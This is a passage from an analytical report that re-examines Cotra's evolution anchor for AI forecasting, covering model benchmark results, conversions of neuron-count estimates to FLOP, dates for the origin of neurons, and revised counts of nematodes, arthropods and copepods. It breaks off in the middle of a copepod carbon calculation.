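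The results go far beyond anything a nematode can do. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to solve long-standing open problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC-AGI-3 score is especially relevant because Cotra pointed out in 2020 that no model could yet learn a complex new skill, such as a game, from a few minutes of experience. Quick learning was her main example of an ability that might require as much computation to produce as evolution used.

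Even so, the best models fall short of people at some ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and a later version of Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Cotra's threshold is also much higher than good test scores, since she had in mind a model that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The training runs of 2026 therefore don't rule out the evolution anchor. But they do show that developers can produce mathematical reasoning and quick learning with about a hundred-trillionth of 10^41 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their methods are no more efficient than natural selection.

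Developers will not use the full 10^41 FLOP any time soon. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, closing the remaining gap of 14 orders of magnitude would take 20 years. But Bhatia reported that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year and will be comparable to New York's current consumption by 2030. Sixteen more doublings, by 2046, would bring it to about 65,000 times that consumption.

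### What went wrong with the forecast

Cotra forecast that transformative AI would arrive around the 2050s. In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that date no longer plausible, with current estimates running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He still thought Cotra had got most things right, including that spending on data centres would rise and that more computation would keep producing better models.

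The main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. According to the Epoch AI data that Alexander used, efficiency grew 3.0-fold a year and the computation available to developers grew 3.6-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the rate of about 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied.

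She had taken her figure mainly from one paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, reasoning that researchers could not work directly on a task that no model could yet do. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to improve, than on easy ones.

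Because the error compounds, six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year multiplies effective compute by 1.5 million, compared with about 2,000 at 3.6-fold a year. Efficiency gains also affect the comparison with evolution, because Cotra's requirements are for 2020 methods. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with those methods. By this report's calculation, that is within about a factor of 14 of the median for her short-horizon hypothesis, roughly 10^31 FLOP, but still eleven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

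Cotra also described algorithmic progress as the part of her model she had thought about least. Neglecting it pushed her forecast back by decades, while neglecting the evolution anchor did almost no harm. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

Alexander mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times Cotra's figure, and does not explain the difference. He also writes that the anchor treats all animals except nematodes as a "rounding error", and adds that this is true. But Cotra thought that small and large animals contribute similar amounts today, and in her calculation the human population of 2020 performs 70% as much computation as the nematodes.

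A mistake of four orders of magnitude in the evolution anchor makes little difference to the forecast because of how Cotra combined the hypotheses. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses together have a probability of 35%, and the medium-horizon one brings the total to 65%, so the median lies in the medium-horizon range. Moving the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 leaves the same share of the probability above the median. The evolution anchor would dominate a plain average of FLOP, because 10% of 10^41 is 10^40, which is a hundred times the long-horizon median even before applying that hypothesis's 15% weight.

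## The estimates converted to common units

Shulman and Bostrom's figure is a speed and Cotra's is a total, so they can't be compared as published. At Paul Christiano's request, Ray estimated in *How many neurons are there?* (2017) how many neurons are alive today and how many neuron-years have passed since animals appeared, but gave no figure in FLOP.

Converting all three estimates to neuron-years shows how much of the difference between them comes from the number of neurons and how much from the computation assigned to each neuron.

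### Ray's count of living neurons

For each group of animals, Ray multiplied the population by the neuron count of a well-studied animal of similar size. The total is 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 neurons.

| Group | Model animal and its neurons | Neurons in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | *C. elegans*, 302 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Small land arthropods | Springtail, about 5,800; fruit fly, 100,000 to 200,000 | 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 |
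| Fish | Mostly zebrafish, 5 million | 4 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | A small lizard, about 11 million | 2 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 |
| Copepods and similar plankton | Copepod, under 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Krill | Honeybee, just under a million | 10^21 |
| Humans and domestic animals | Various | 6 × 10^20 |
| Wild mammals | Rabbit, about 490 million | 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 |
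| Wild birds | Great tit, 226 million | 7 × 10^19 |

Nematodes, small land arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) and fish contribute roughly equal numbers, though nematodes may contribute many more. All other groups are negligible. Ray left out earthworms, parasitic nematodes and small animals living on trees, but thought the total was robust to within an order of magnitude, because it would fall much only if the estimates for all three large groups were far too high.

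Ray's summary and full text give different nematode figures. The low end in the summary can be reproduced from soil and ocean-floor counts. Samples from 12 sites around the world averaged 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. Ray doubled the count to allow for worms below the top 10 centimetres, which gave 2.96 × 10^20 in all soils. A review of 128 ocean-floor studies added 9 × 10^19. Multiplying the sum by 302 neurons per worm gives 1.17 × 10^23 neurons. The high end seems to come from an older source that mentions "several million" nematodes per square metre of land and sea floor. By this report's calculation, five million per square metre over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres gives 7.7 × 10^23 neurons, which matches Ray's figure exactly.

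The full text gives 2.23 × 10^23 to 2.73 × 10^24 instead. The high end requires 9.03 × 10^21 nematodes, exactly 100 times Ray's own ocean-floor figure, so the exponent is probably wrong. That many nematodes would mean 25 million on every square metre of sea floor, whereas the summary refers to hundreds of thousands. The full text also gives a higher total for all animals, 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 neurons. The summary's figures are better to use.

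### Why the insects shrank

Ray originally gave every land arthropod as many neurons as a fruit fly. Carl Shulman called this "very dubious" in the comments on the announcement, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2017). He pointed out that fruit flies have much bigger brains than the median insect and that larger insects are rarer. In his example, animals of three sizes, each 100 times heavier than the last, make up equal shares of a fixed total mass. Treating every animal as medium-sized then overstates the total mass about thirtyfold, because most of the animals are small.

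The objection applies equally to Shulman's own paper with Bostrom, which had made the same assumption five years earlier. Both estimates also assume 10^19 insects. Ray found that the surveys behind that figure had mostly counted springtails, which are tiny wingless relatives of insects, and mites, which are arachnids.

Ray accepted the criticism and now assumes that only 1–5% of the arthropods have as many neurons as a fruit fly. The rest are assigned 5,800 neurons each, a figure that Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animals, obtained by scaling a fruit fly's neurons down to a springtail's body size. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons. The change cut the arthropod total from at least 10^24 neurons to between 10^23 and 2 × 10^23. Tomasik noticed that insects, nematodes and fish then had about the same total number of neurons, and suggested that, as a general rule, the number of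 animals multiplied by the neurons in each might be constant. The evidence for this rule is weak because it comes from only three groups, and the estimate for each could be off by a factor of several.

### From living neurons to neuron-years

The web version, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, estimates the historical total at 1 × 10^32 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, depending on the assumptions made about the past.

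For the high bound, Ray assumed that the number of neurons has stayed proportional to the total mass of multicellular life since the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago, when many groups of animals appeared in a short time. Ray took a biomass figure for each 100-million-year stretch from a published chart. Adding up the results gave 6.84 × 10^32 neuron-years, or an average of about 1.3 × 10^24 living neurons, slightly more than Ray's highest figure for today. This method is weak because plants make up most of multicellular biomass, so it assumes that animal numbers, including those of sea-floor worms, rose and fell with the mass of plants.

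The low bound is simpler:

2.29 × 10^23 neurons × 470 million years = 1.08 × 10^32 neuron-years

The number of neurons is the low estimate for today, and 470 million years is the time since insects evolved. Ray reasoned that insects account for many of the world's neurons and colonised land at about the same time as plants, so they probably filled new niches instead of replacing earlier animals. Insects diversified slowly and began to fly only about 324 million years ago, so applying today's count to the whole period overcounts the early insects. Ray hoped this would offset leaving out the animals that lived before them.

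That reasoning suited the original fruit-fly figures better than the revised ones. In the revised low estimate, nematodes have about half of all neurons and land arthropods less than a third, so the origin of insects is no longer an obvious starting point. But starting at 540 million years ago would raise the low bound by only 15%. The error could be much larger if populations in the distant past were very different from today's, since the low bound doesn't account for such differences.

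Humans account for a tiny share of total neuron-years. Ray estimated that 1.07 × 10^11 humans have ever lived, with an average lifespan of 30 years. At 86 billion neurons each, they come to about 3 × 10^23 neuron-years by this report's calculation. All the animals alive today accumulate that many in about a year or less.

### A second count for vertebrates

Ray separately estimated 1.5 × 10^31 to 5.3 × 10^31 neuron-years for vertebrates, almost all of them in fish. Ray starts the calculation 360 million years ago, when sharks diversified, reasoning that many kinds of predator could thrive only once fish were plentiful.

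João Fabiano later made another count to help compare the moral importance of different animals, and it informed the book *What We Owe the Future*. In *Vertebrate neuron counts*, Fabiano (2023) attributes 77.4% of all vertebrate neuron-years to fish and 21% to amphibians, whose share today is only 2.4%. Fabiano allowed vertebrate populations to change over time, whereas Ray assumed that land vertebrates had stayed at their present level for at least 300 million years, which made their contribution trivial. The difference shows that present-day populations can be a poor guide to past ones, although Fabiano's amphibian figure depends on a single 1969 neuron count for one species of frog.

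The two also disagree about the typical fish. Ray's high estimate assumes that most are like the bristlemouth, a deep-sea fish weighing about 0.3 grams, and have 5 million neurons each. Fabiano's average fish weighs 5.7 grams and has 19.9 million. Putting Fabiano's neuron count into Ray's calculation without also changing the weight would be a mistake. With both changed, the same mass of fish would contain about 18 times fewer animals with four times as many neurons each, so the total would fall by a factor of about four.

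Fabiano's shares imply even fewer fish neurons. In those shares, humans have 4% of living vertebrate neurons, and Ray's figure for humans is 6.3 × 10^20. This report's calculation from those numbers gives about 1.4 × 10^22 neurons for all fish, a third of Ray's low estimate. Fish may therefore rank well below nematodes and arthropods in total neurons.

### All the estimates in one table

This report converted each estimate as follows.

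1. Shulman and Bostrom have 10^25 neurons alive for a billion years, which is 10^34 neuron-years.
2. Their speeds have to be sustained for one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds. Multiplying 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s by that gives totals of 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.
3. Cotra has 10^21 nematodes. With 302 neurons each, over 600 million years, they come to 1.8 × 10^32 neuron-years.
4. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode, divided by 302, is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron.
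5. Ray gives no computation per neuron, so the table uses Cotra's 33 FLOP/s.

Two other estimates start from energy and cannot be converted to neuron-years. Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to estimate how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) replaced that minimum with the efficiency of the human brain and of the whole human body.

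| Estimate | Neuron-years | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | 10^34 | 0.001 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| The same, from their stated inputs | 10^34 | 1 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Ray, low | 1.1 × 10^32 | 33 (borrowed) | 1.1 × 10^41 |
| Ray, high | 6.8 × 10^32 | 33 (borrowed) | 7 × 10^41 |
| Cotra | 1.8 × 10^32 | 33 | 1.9 × 10^41 (published as 10^41) |
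| Erdil, from energy | – | – | 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain efficiency | – | – | 6 × 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, whole-body efficiency | – | – | 2 × 10^40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt present their figures as upper bounds, but both are lower than Cotra's estimate and look far too low for the method described. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. A human brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, by this report's calculation, the sunlight would power about 3 × 10^47 FLOP, millions of times the published bound. Either they started from much less energy than reaches the Earth or their calculation contains an error. Their result is therefore weak support for Cotra's figure, even though it is close to 10^41.

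The Median Group, a small research organisation, also built a quick model of brain computation over evolutionary history from estimates of animal biomass, brain-to-body ratios and the computation performed by brains. The group spent a couple of hours on it to check the rough order of magnitude, and expected that more work would change the numbers. It concluded that foreseeable computing power will not be enough to simulate evolution. Almost any total in the table would support the same conclusion, so the model is little help in choosing between them.

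### Where the disagreement comes from

Cotra and Ray nearly agree on neuron-years. Cotra's figure lies between Ray's two bounds and is less than twice the lower one. The two estimates are not completely independent, since both took some animal population figures from the same blog post by Tomasik, and Christiano, who commissioned Ray's estimate, also advised on Cotra's. But Ray estimated the number of nematodes separately, from soil and sea-floor samples, at between 4 × 10^20 and 2.6 × 10^21, a range that includes Cotra's 10^21.

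The estimates agree partly by luck. Cotra leaves out arthropods and fish, which account for about half of the neurons in Ray's low estimate, but counts 600 million years instead of 470 million, which partly offsets the omission.

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of neuron-years is about 55 times Cotra's. They count 1.7 times as many years, and the rest of the gap comes from the number of neurons alive at once. The fruit-fly assumption explains only a small part of that difference in neurons. Most of it comes from the order of magnitude they added for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which amounts to 9 × 10^24 neurons. Ray's highest figures for the four named groups total about 3 × 10^21 neurons, roughly 3,000 times fewer. Including all nematodes and fish raises Ray's total to only a tenth of the neurons Shulman and Bostrom added.

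The computation per neuron can make a far bigger difference. The table below shows the ratio between the computation per neuron for each type of neuron model in the 2012 paper and Cotra's 33 FLOP/s. The right-hand column shows that ratio multiplied by the factor of 55 for neuron-years.

| Model in the 2012 paper | FLOP/s per neuron | Relative to Cotra | Total relative to Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
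| Groups of neurons, cheapest version | 1 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 10^3 | 30 | 1,700 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 36,000 | 2 million |
| Multicompartment, most detailed version | 1.2 × 10^10 | 360 million | 20 billion |

With the model that requires the least computation, the two totals are almost the same, because Shulman and Bostrom's larger number of neurons offsets their lower computation per neuron. With the most detailed model, the choice of model accounts for nearly nine of the ten orders of magnitude between the totals. A perfect census of every animal that ever lived would remove only the factor of 55 from the disagreement.

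Estimates that agree on neuron-years can still disagree on FLOP, because some neurons perform more computation than others. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. This is 300 times the nematode figure, mainly because human neurons have far more synapses. If fish neurons performed as much computation as human ones, Ray's vertebrate neuron-years would come to between 5 × 10^42 and 2 × 10^43 FLOP by this report's calculation, at least 25 times Cotra's total for nematodes. At a tenth of the human rate, the fish total would still be larger than the nematode total.

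## When the first neurons appeared

The published estimates start at different dates, from a billion years ago for Shulman and Bostrom to 470 million years ago for Ray's low bound. Cotra started with the first animals, 600 million years ago, assuming that neurons are about as old. But sponges have no neurons, and neither do placozoans, which are tiny flat sea animals, so neurons could be younger than the first animals. Biologists also disagree by about 200 million years over when the first animals lived.

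### Fossils and molecular clocks

The oldest undisputed animal fossils are 574 million years old. They include *Charnia*, a soft-bodied sea creature. It probably had no muscles or nervous system, according to *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The oldest good fossil from a group whose living members have neurons is *Auroralumina*, a relative of jellyfish that lived at least 561 million years ago. Neurons almost certainly existed by then, but fossils can't show how much earlier they appeared.

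To go further back, biologists use molecular clocks. After two lineages separate, each accumulates its own changes in DNA, and therefore in its proteins. In the simplest case,

changes per site = 2 × rate of change × time since the split

where a site is one position in the sequence, and the factor of two is there because both lineages change. The sequences of living animals supply only the left-hand side. A fast rate over a short time leaves the same differences as a slow rate over a long time. dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals*, estimated an average rate of 0.089 changes per site per 100 million years. By this report's calculation, a split 600 million years ago would leave about 1.07 changes per site at that rate (a site can change more than once). If the rate were a quarter lower, the same differences would take 800 million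 years.

Researchers need fossils to separate the rate of evolution from the time elapsed. A group's oldest fossil gives its minimum age. For a maximum, researchers look for older rocks that should have preserved members of the group but contain none. They usually leave a 2.5% chance that the group is older than this maximum. They also let the rate differ between branches, because it varies a great deal. In one of dos Reis and colleagues' models, the plausible rates after 500 million years of evolution span two orders of magnitude.

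### Older dates, younger dates and older dates again

Molecular clock studies from the 2010s put the last common ancestor of living animals before 650 million years ago. Dos Reis and colleagues compared 203 proteins and got a combined range of 833 to 650 million years ago across several interpretations of the fossil record, models of how rates of evolution vary, and ways of dividing up the data. Dohrmann and Wörheide (2017), in *Dating early animal evolution using phylogenomic data*, used 128 proteins and a better sample of sponges and other early branches. They found that the main animal lineages had separated before about 720 million years ago, when the first of two long global glaciations began.

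Carlisle and colleagues got a much younger date by changing the maximum ages. Two fossil deposits in China, Lantian and Weng'an, preserve algae and other soft organisms in fine detail but contain no definite animals. New measurements had dated Lantian to about 602 million years ago and Weng'an to about 587 million, both younger than geologists had thought. If animals are missing because they had not yet evolved, they must have originated late. Carlisle and colleagues therefore set the maximum for all animals at 609 million years and obtained a range of 613 to 593 million, in the Ediacaran period (635 to 538 million years ago). *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* (2026) also gives an Ediacaran date for sponges, 615 to 579 million years ago.

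The fossils narrow the range more than the proteins do. When Carlisle and colleagues ran one version of their analysis without molecular data, the fossil limits put the first animals at 610 to 588 million years ago. Adding the protein data narrowed that to 599 to 590 million.

In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lack of animal fossils shows that animals did not yet exist. They studied the Kheseen deposit in Mongolia, which has many of the same microfossils as Weng'an, preserved in the same way and equally well. It contains no definite animals either, yet it formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals were certainly flourishing elsewhere. Something about these environments, or about how fossils form in them, must have kept animals out of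 the record, and the same could be true of Weng'an. They make a similar argument about Lantian by comparing it with a younger Chinese deposit.

They then reran the clock with different maximum ages and left the minimum ages unchanged:

| Evidence for the maximum | Maximum age (million years) | Estimated age of the first animals (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Weng'an, China | about 590 | 590 ± 3 |
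| Chuar Group, United States | 751 | 746 ± 27 |
| Svanbergfjellet Formation, Svalbard | 791 | 772 ± 40 |
| Bitter Springs Group, Australia | about 830 | 791 ± 54 |
| Lakhanda Group, Siberia | about 1,000 | 814 ± 90 |
| Too little oxygen for animals before this date | about 2,300 | 814 ± 90 |

In the first four rows, the estimate follows the maximum the researchers choose. In the last two, it stops changing even though the maximum more than doubles, so the sequences and the other fossils rule out an origin much before 900 million years ago. Lole Durbin and colleagues favour an origin 800 to 700 million years ago.

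Their other evidence comes from biomarkers, traces of fats in old rocks. Some rocks at least 650 million years old contain molecules that closely resemble those made by living sponges. Carlisle and colleagues doubted this evidence because other organisms might have produced the molecules, whereas Lole Durbin and colleagues see a consensus emerging in its favour. Even if the molecules did come from sponges, they wouldn't show that neurons existed, because sponges have none. The younger date for animals remains possible, but its main support, the absence of animals from two deposits, now looks weak.

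### Sponges or comb jellies first

The estimated age of neurons also depends on the order in which the early animal lineages branched. Living animals belong to five lineages: sponges, comb jellies, placozoans, cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and bilaterians (including worms, insects and vertebrates). Comb jellies have neurons and look like jellyfish, but the two groups are not closely related.

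If sponges split off first, neurons could have evolved once, after that split. If comb jellies split off first, either the first animals already had neurons and sponges lost them, or neurons evolved twice. The branching order alone can't show which of these happened, because animals may lose a complex trait more easily than they gain it. *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* (2015) notes, for example, that insects have lost their wings many times. Proof that sponges split off first wouldn't establish that neurons evolved only once, either. *A single neuron subset governs a single coactive neuron circuit* (2021) points out that comb jellies could have evolved their neurons separately whichever group split off first.

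Biologists took sponges to be the first branch of the animal tree until 2008, when a study of 77 species put comb jellies there instead. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026) explains why dozens of later studies have failed to agree. The first two splits may have been less than five million years apart, leaving few genetic changes from that interval, and some 600 million years of later changes have obscured them. The result can also depend on which non-animals researchers use for comparison and on how they assume proteins change. In *Evidence for sponges as sister to all other animals*, Redmond and McLysaght (2021) found that key datasets no longer supported comb jellies as the first branch when analyzed with more realistic models.

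*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) looked at the positions of genes instead of their sequences. When two chromosomes fuse and their genes then mix, later rearrangements are very unlikely to separate the genes again. Animals that share such a fusion therefore probably inherited it from a common ancestor. The paper reports seven fusions shared by sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians, and in four of them the genes had also mixed. In comb jellies the same groups of genes are still on separate chromosomes, as they are in single-celled relatives of animals. This implies that comb jellies branched off before the fusions happened.

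But each group contains only 5 to 29 genes, and some could be together by chance. Schultz and colleagues estimated that chance by shuffling the genes of every species independently. Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, objected that this ignores how similar the chromosomes of related animals are to begin with. When he added an exact copy of one species to a dataset, the groupings looked more significant, even though the copy contained no new information. With a test that avoids this error, only three of the seven fusions kept their statistical support. In two of those three, the genes have not mixed thoroughly, so the fusion could still be reversed.

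In *Science* in November 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King made the most prominent recent case that sponges came first, based on many analyses of new and existing data. The journal retracted the paper three months later at their request. According to *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026), unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and the software could not properly handle another step. Casey Dunn, who led the 2008 study and helped find the errors, told Scientific American that the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. The retraction does not affect Redmond and McLysaght's earlier evidence for sponges, and the question is still open.

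The branching order makes little difference to the dates. Carlisle and colleagues date the first animals to between 616 and 595 million years ago if comb jellies branched first, and to between 610 and 592 million years ago if sponges did.

### Nerve nets without synapses

Comb jelly neurons differ from those of other animals in a basic way, as they might if neurons evolved twice. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs part of the nervous system of a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, from electron microscope images. Five neurons in its nerve net shared one continuous membrane, with no synapses between them. Camillo Golgi proposed in the nineteenth century that all nervous systems were continuous networks like this, but electron microscopes later revealed gaps between the neurons of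 other animals.

The comb jelly does have synapses elsewhere, which carry signals from sensory cells to the net and from the net to the cells that drive its swimming. Burkhardt and colleagues examined only an early life stage of one species, but *Revisiting nerve nets* (2026) cites later studies that also describe fused nets in comb jellies.

A fused net is weak evidence for a separate origin, however, because comb jellies might have inherited ordinary neurons that later fused. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* (2023) argues that neurons did evolve separately in comb jellies, but considers the fusion more likely to be a later specialisation, because a few neurons in other animals also fuse. Its better evidence is that comb jellies have many signalling molecules found in no other animals and lack several of the transmitters that cnidarians and bilaterians share.

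### Three possible starting points

A tally could start with the first animals, the first neurons or the first centralised nervous systems, in which neurons are concentrated in a brain or nerve cord. Molecular clock studies date splits between lineages, so they give only approximate dates for the first neurons and the first centralised systems. The common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians probably had neurons, since both groups do. The first bilaterians are the earliest animals that could plausibly have had a centralised system.

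| Split | Starting point | Carlisle and colleagues | Lole Durbin and colleagues, Svalbard maximum | dos Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living animals | First animals | 613–593 | 772 ± 40 | 833–650 |
| Cnidarians and bilaterians | Neurons probably present | 591–578 | 730 ± 37 | 746–626 |
| Bilaterians | Earliest likely centralised system | 582–569 | 682 ± 33 | 688–596 |

*All dates are in millions of years ago.*

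The first neurons might be as old as the date in the top row, if comb jellies branched off first and neurons evolved only once. They might also be younger than the date in the middle row. *Moving and sensing without input and output* (2015) describes a view in which the lineages split early but evolved nervous systems separately and much later, near the start of the Cambrian about 540 million years ago.

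For a similar reason, centralised nervous systems could be younger than the first bilaterians. Distantly related bilaterians use similar genes to lay out their nervous systems, which led some biologists to conclude that their common ancestor had a brain and a nerve cord. Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, reply that animals with much simpler nervous systems have equally complex networks of these genes. Sharing these genes therefore doesn't prove that the ancestor had a brain.

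### The effect on the total

This report calculated how the starting date changes the total, using Cotra's constant 10^25 FLOP/s:

| Start (million years ago) | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^41 |
| 600 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^41 |
| 700 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^41 |
| 800 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^41 |
| 900 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^41 |

Moving the start date from 540 to 800 million years ago multiplies the total by 1.48 (0.17 orders of magnitude). Cotra's rounding of 600 million years to 10^16 seconds changes the total by more.

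Even the factor of 1.48 is probably too high, because it assumes that the earliest animals with neurons were as numerous as animals are today. If the computation rate before 540 million years ago averaged 1% of the later rate, the extra 260 million years would add only about 0.5% to the total.

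## How many small animals have been alive at once

The number of animals alive at once is far less certain than the start date. Cotra's range for nematodes, 10^20 to 10^22, came from a compilation on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, where he calls his figures "amateur estimates". For soil, Tomasik took densities of 10^5 to 10^8 worms per square metre from the literature and multiplied them by 10^14 square metres of productive land, which gives 10^19 to 10^22. He assumed that the sea holds a comparable number. Researchers have since counted several groups of small animals much more carefully.

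### Nematodes in soil

The best count of soil nematodes comes from van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They gathered 6,759 soil samples from every continent, with the worms in each counted under a microscope. The median count ranged from 81 worms per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts to 2,329 in tundra.

To cover the rest of the world, they averaged the samples outside Antarctica within 1,876 squares of about one square kilometre each and matched each square with 73 maps of climate, soil, vegetation and human activity. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the number of nematodes from the maps. Adding up the predictions for all land gave 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, plus or minus 0.64 × 10^20.

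The model predicts any single square poorly, explaining only 43% of the variation in data held back from training. These errors partly cancel in a global sum, so they matter less than the worms that the counts missed. The samples cover only the top 15 centimetres of soil and leave out the leaf litter, where nematodes are dense in parts of the tropics. The methods for separating worms from soil also recover less than half of them in some samples. The published margin of error is based on the model's errors and does not account for the missed worms.

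If extraction missed half the worms everywhere, and deeper soil and litter held as many worms as the surveyed layer, the total would be 1.8 × 10^21. This report uses 8 × 10^20 as its central figure for soil, with a range of 4 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21. The top of Tomasik's range for soil is more than 20 times the surveyed total and now looks far too high.

A small number of samples can easily mislead, because a few very rich soils hold a large share of the worms. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) presents an expanded version of the dataset. Its mean is 2,653 worms per 100 grams, three times the median, compared with a mean of 992 across Ray's 12 sites.

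### Nematodes on the sea floor

Nobody has made an equally detailed map of marine nematodes, but Wei, Rowe and colleagues (2010), in *Global Patterns and Predictions of Seafloor Biomass Using Random Forests*, compiled 1,148 counts of meiofauna, the animals small enough to live between grains of sediment. The counts fall with depth along the line

log10(animals per square metre) = 5.73 − 0.000125 × depth in metres

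This report used the line to estimate the number of marine nematodes:

1. At the ocean's average depth of about 3,700 metres, the line gives 10^5.27, or 1.9 × 10^5 animals per square metre.
2. The sea floor covers about 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, so it holds about 7 × 10^19 meiofauna.
3. Nematodes made up 85–93% of the meiofauna at the Atlantic sites in *Changes in Nematode Communities in Different Physiographic Sites of the Condor Seamount*. At a similar share worldwide, there are about 6 × 10^19.

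One of those Atlantic sites, away from the seamount, had 159,000 nematodes per square metre, close to the density in step 1. But a line fitted to logarithms gives the density at a typical place, and the true average is higher because some places have many more nematodes. If the counts scatter around the line by half an order of magnitude, the average is about twice as high, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^20 nematodes. Ray's figure, from a different review, was 9 × 10^19.

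*What are “marine meiofauna”?*, a web page from the US ocean agency NOAA, gives a much larger "rough estimate" of 10^21 nematodes in the ocean, without a derivation. That would require an average of 2.8 million per square metre over the whole sea floor, five times the density that Wei and colleagues' line gives at the shoreline. This report uses 10^20 but keeps 10^21 as an upper limit because the smallest worms can slip through the sieves.

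Soil and sea together hold about 9 × 10^20 nematodes, with a range of 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21. Cotra's guess of 10^21 was close, and the range now spans a factor of about six instead of 100.

### Mites, springtails and insects

Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^19 is about right for all land arthropods, but very few of those are insects. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites. They calculated the average density of each group in each biome (a broad zone such as desert or boreal forest) and multiplied it by the biome's area. Boreal forest soils hold about 200,000 arthropods per square metre, and desert soils about 1,000. They estimated the global total for soil at 10^19, with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^19.

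Mites and springtails account for more than 95% of these animals, and about two thirds of those are mites. All other soil arthropods, including ants, termites, beetles and spiders, therefore number fewer than 5 × 10^17, of which about 5 × 10^16 are ants. But insects make up about two thirds of the mass, and termites alone make up about 40%.

Animals above ground add little to the head count. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate their total dry mass at 50 million tonnes, though with data from very few sites. If the average animal weighs as much as a soil ant, 0.84 milligrams dry, that comes to 6 × 10^16 animals by this report's calculation. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the number of insects was therefore probably at least 15 times too high, before any correction for insect brain size.

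The main biases in the data raise the estimate. Field teams tend to sample in the seasons when arthropods are most abundant, and they work mostly in rich countries.

### Copepods

Estimates for copepods, which dominate the animal plankton, differ by a factor of 1,000. Tomasik's table lists about 10^18. The zoologist Geoffrey Boxshall assumed one copepod per litre of seawater and got 1.3 × 10^21. The National Wildlife Federation's *Copepods Cover 70% of the Planet. What Are They?* calls this a likely underestimate, but Tomasik doubts that copepods are so common in the deep ocean, which contains most of the water. If only the top 500 metres had one per litre, the total would be 1.8 × 10^20 by this report's calculation.

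The total mass of plankton offers a check. Clerc, Schickele and colleagues, in *A data-driven assessment of the global community structure of pelagic zooplankton biomass*, used net samples to estimate that animal plankton contain 2.9 billion tonnes of carbon in the top 200 metres and another 0.9 billion between 200 and 500 metres. Crustaceans account for more than half. Suppose that copepods hold 1 billion tonnes of carbon, or 10^15 grams:

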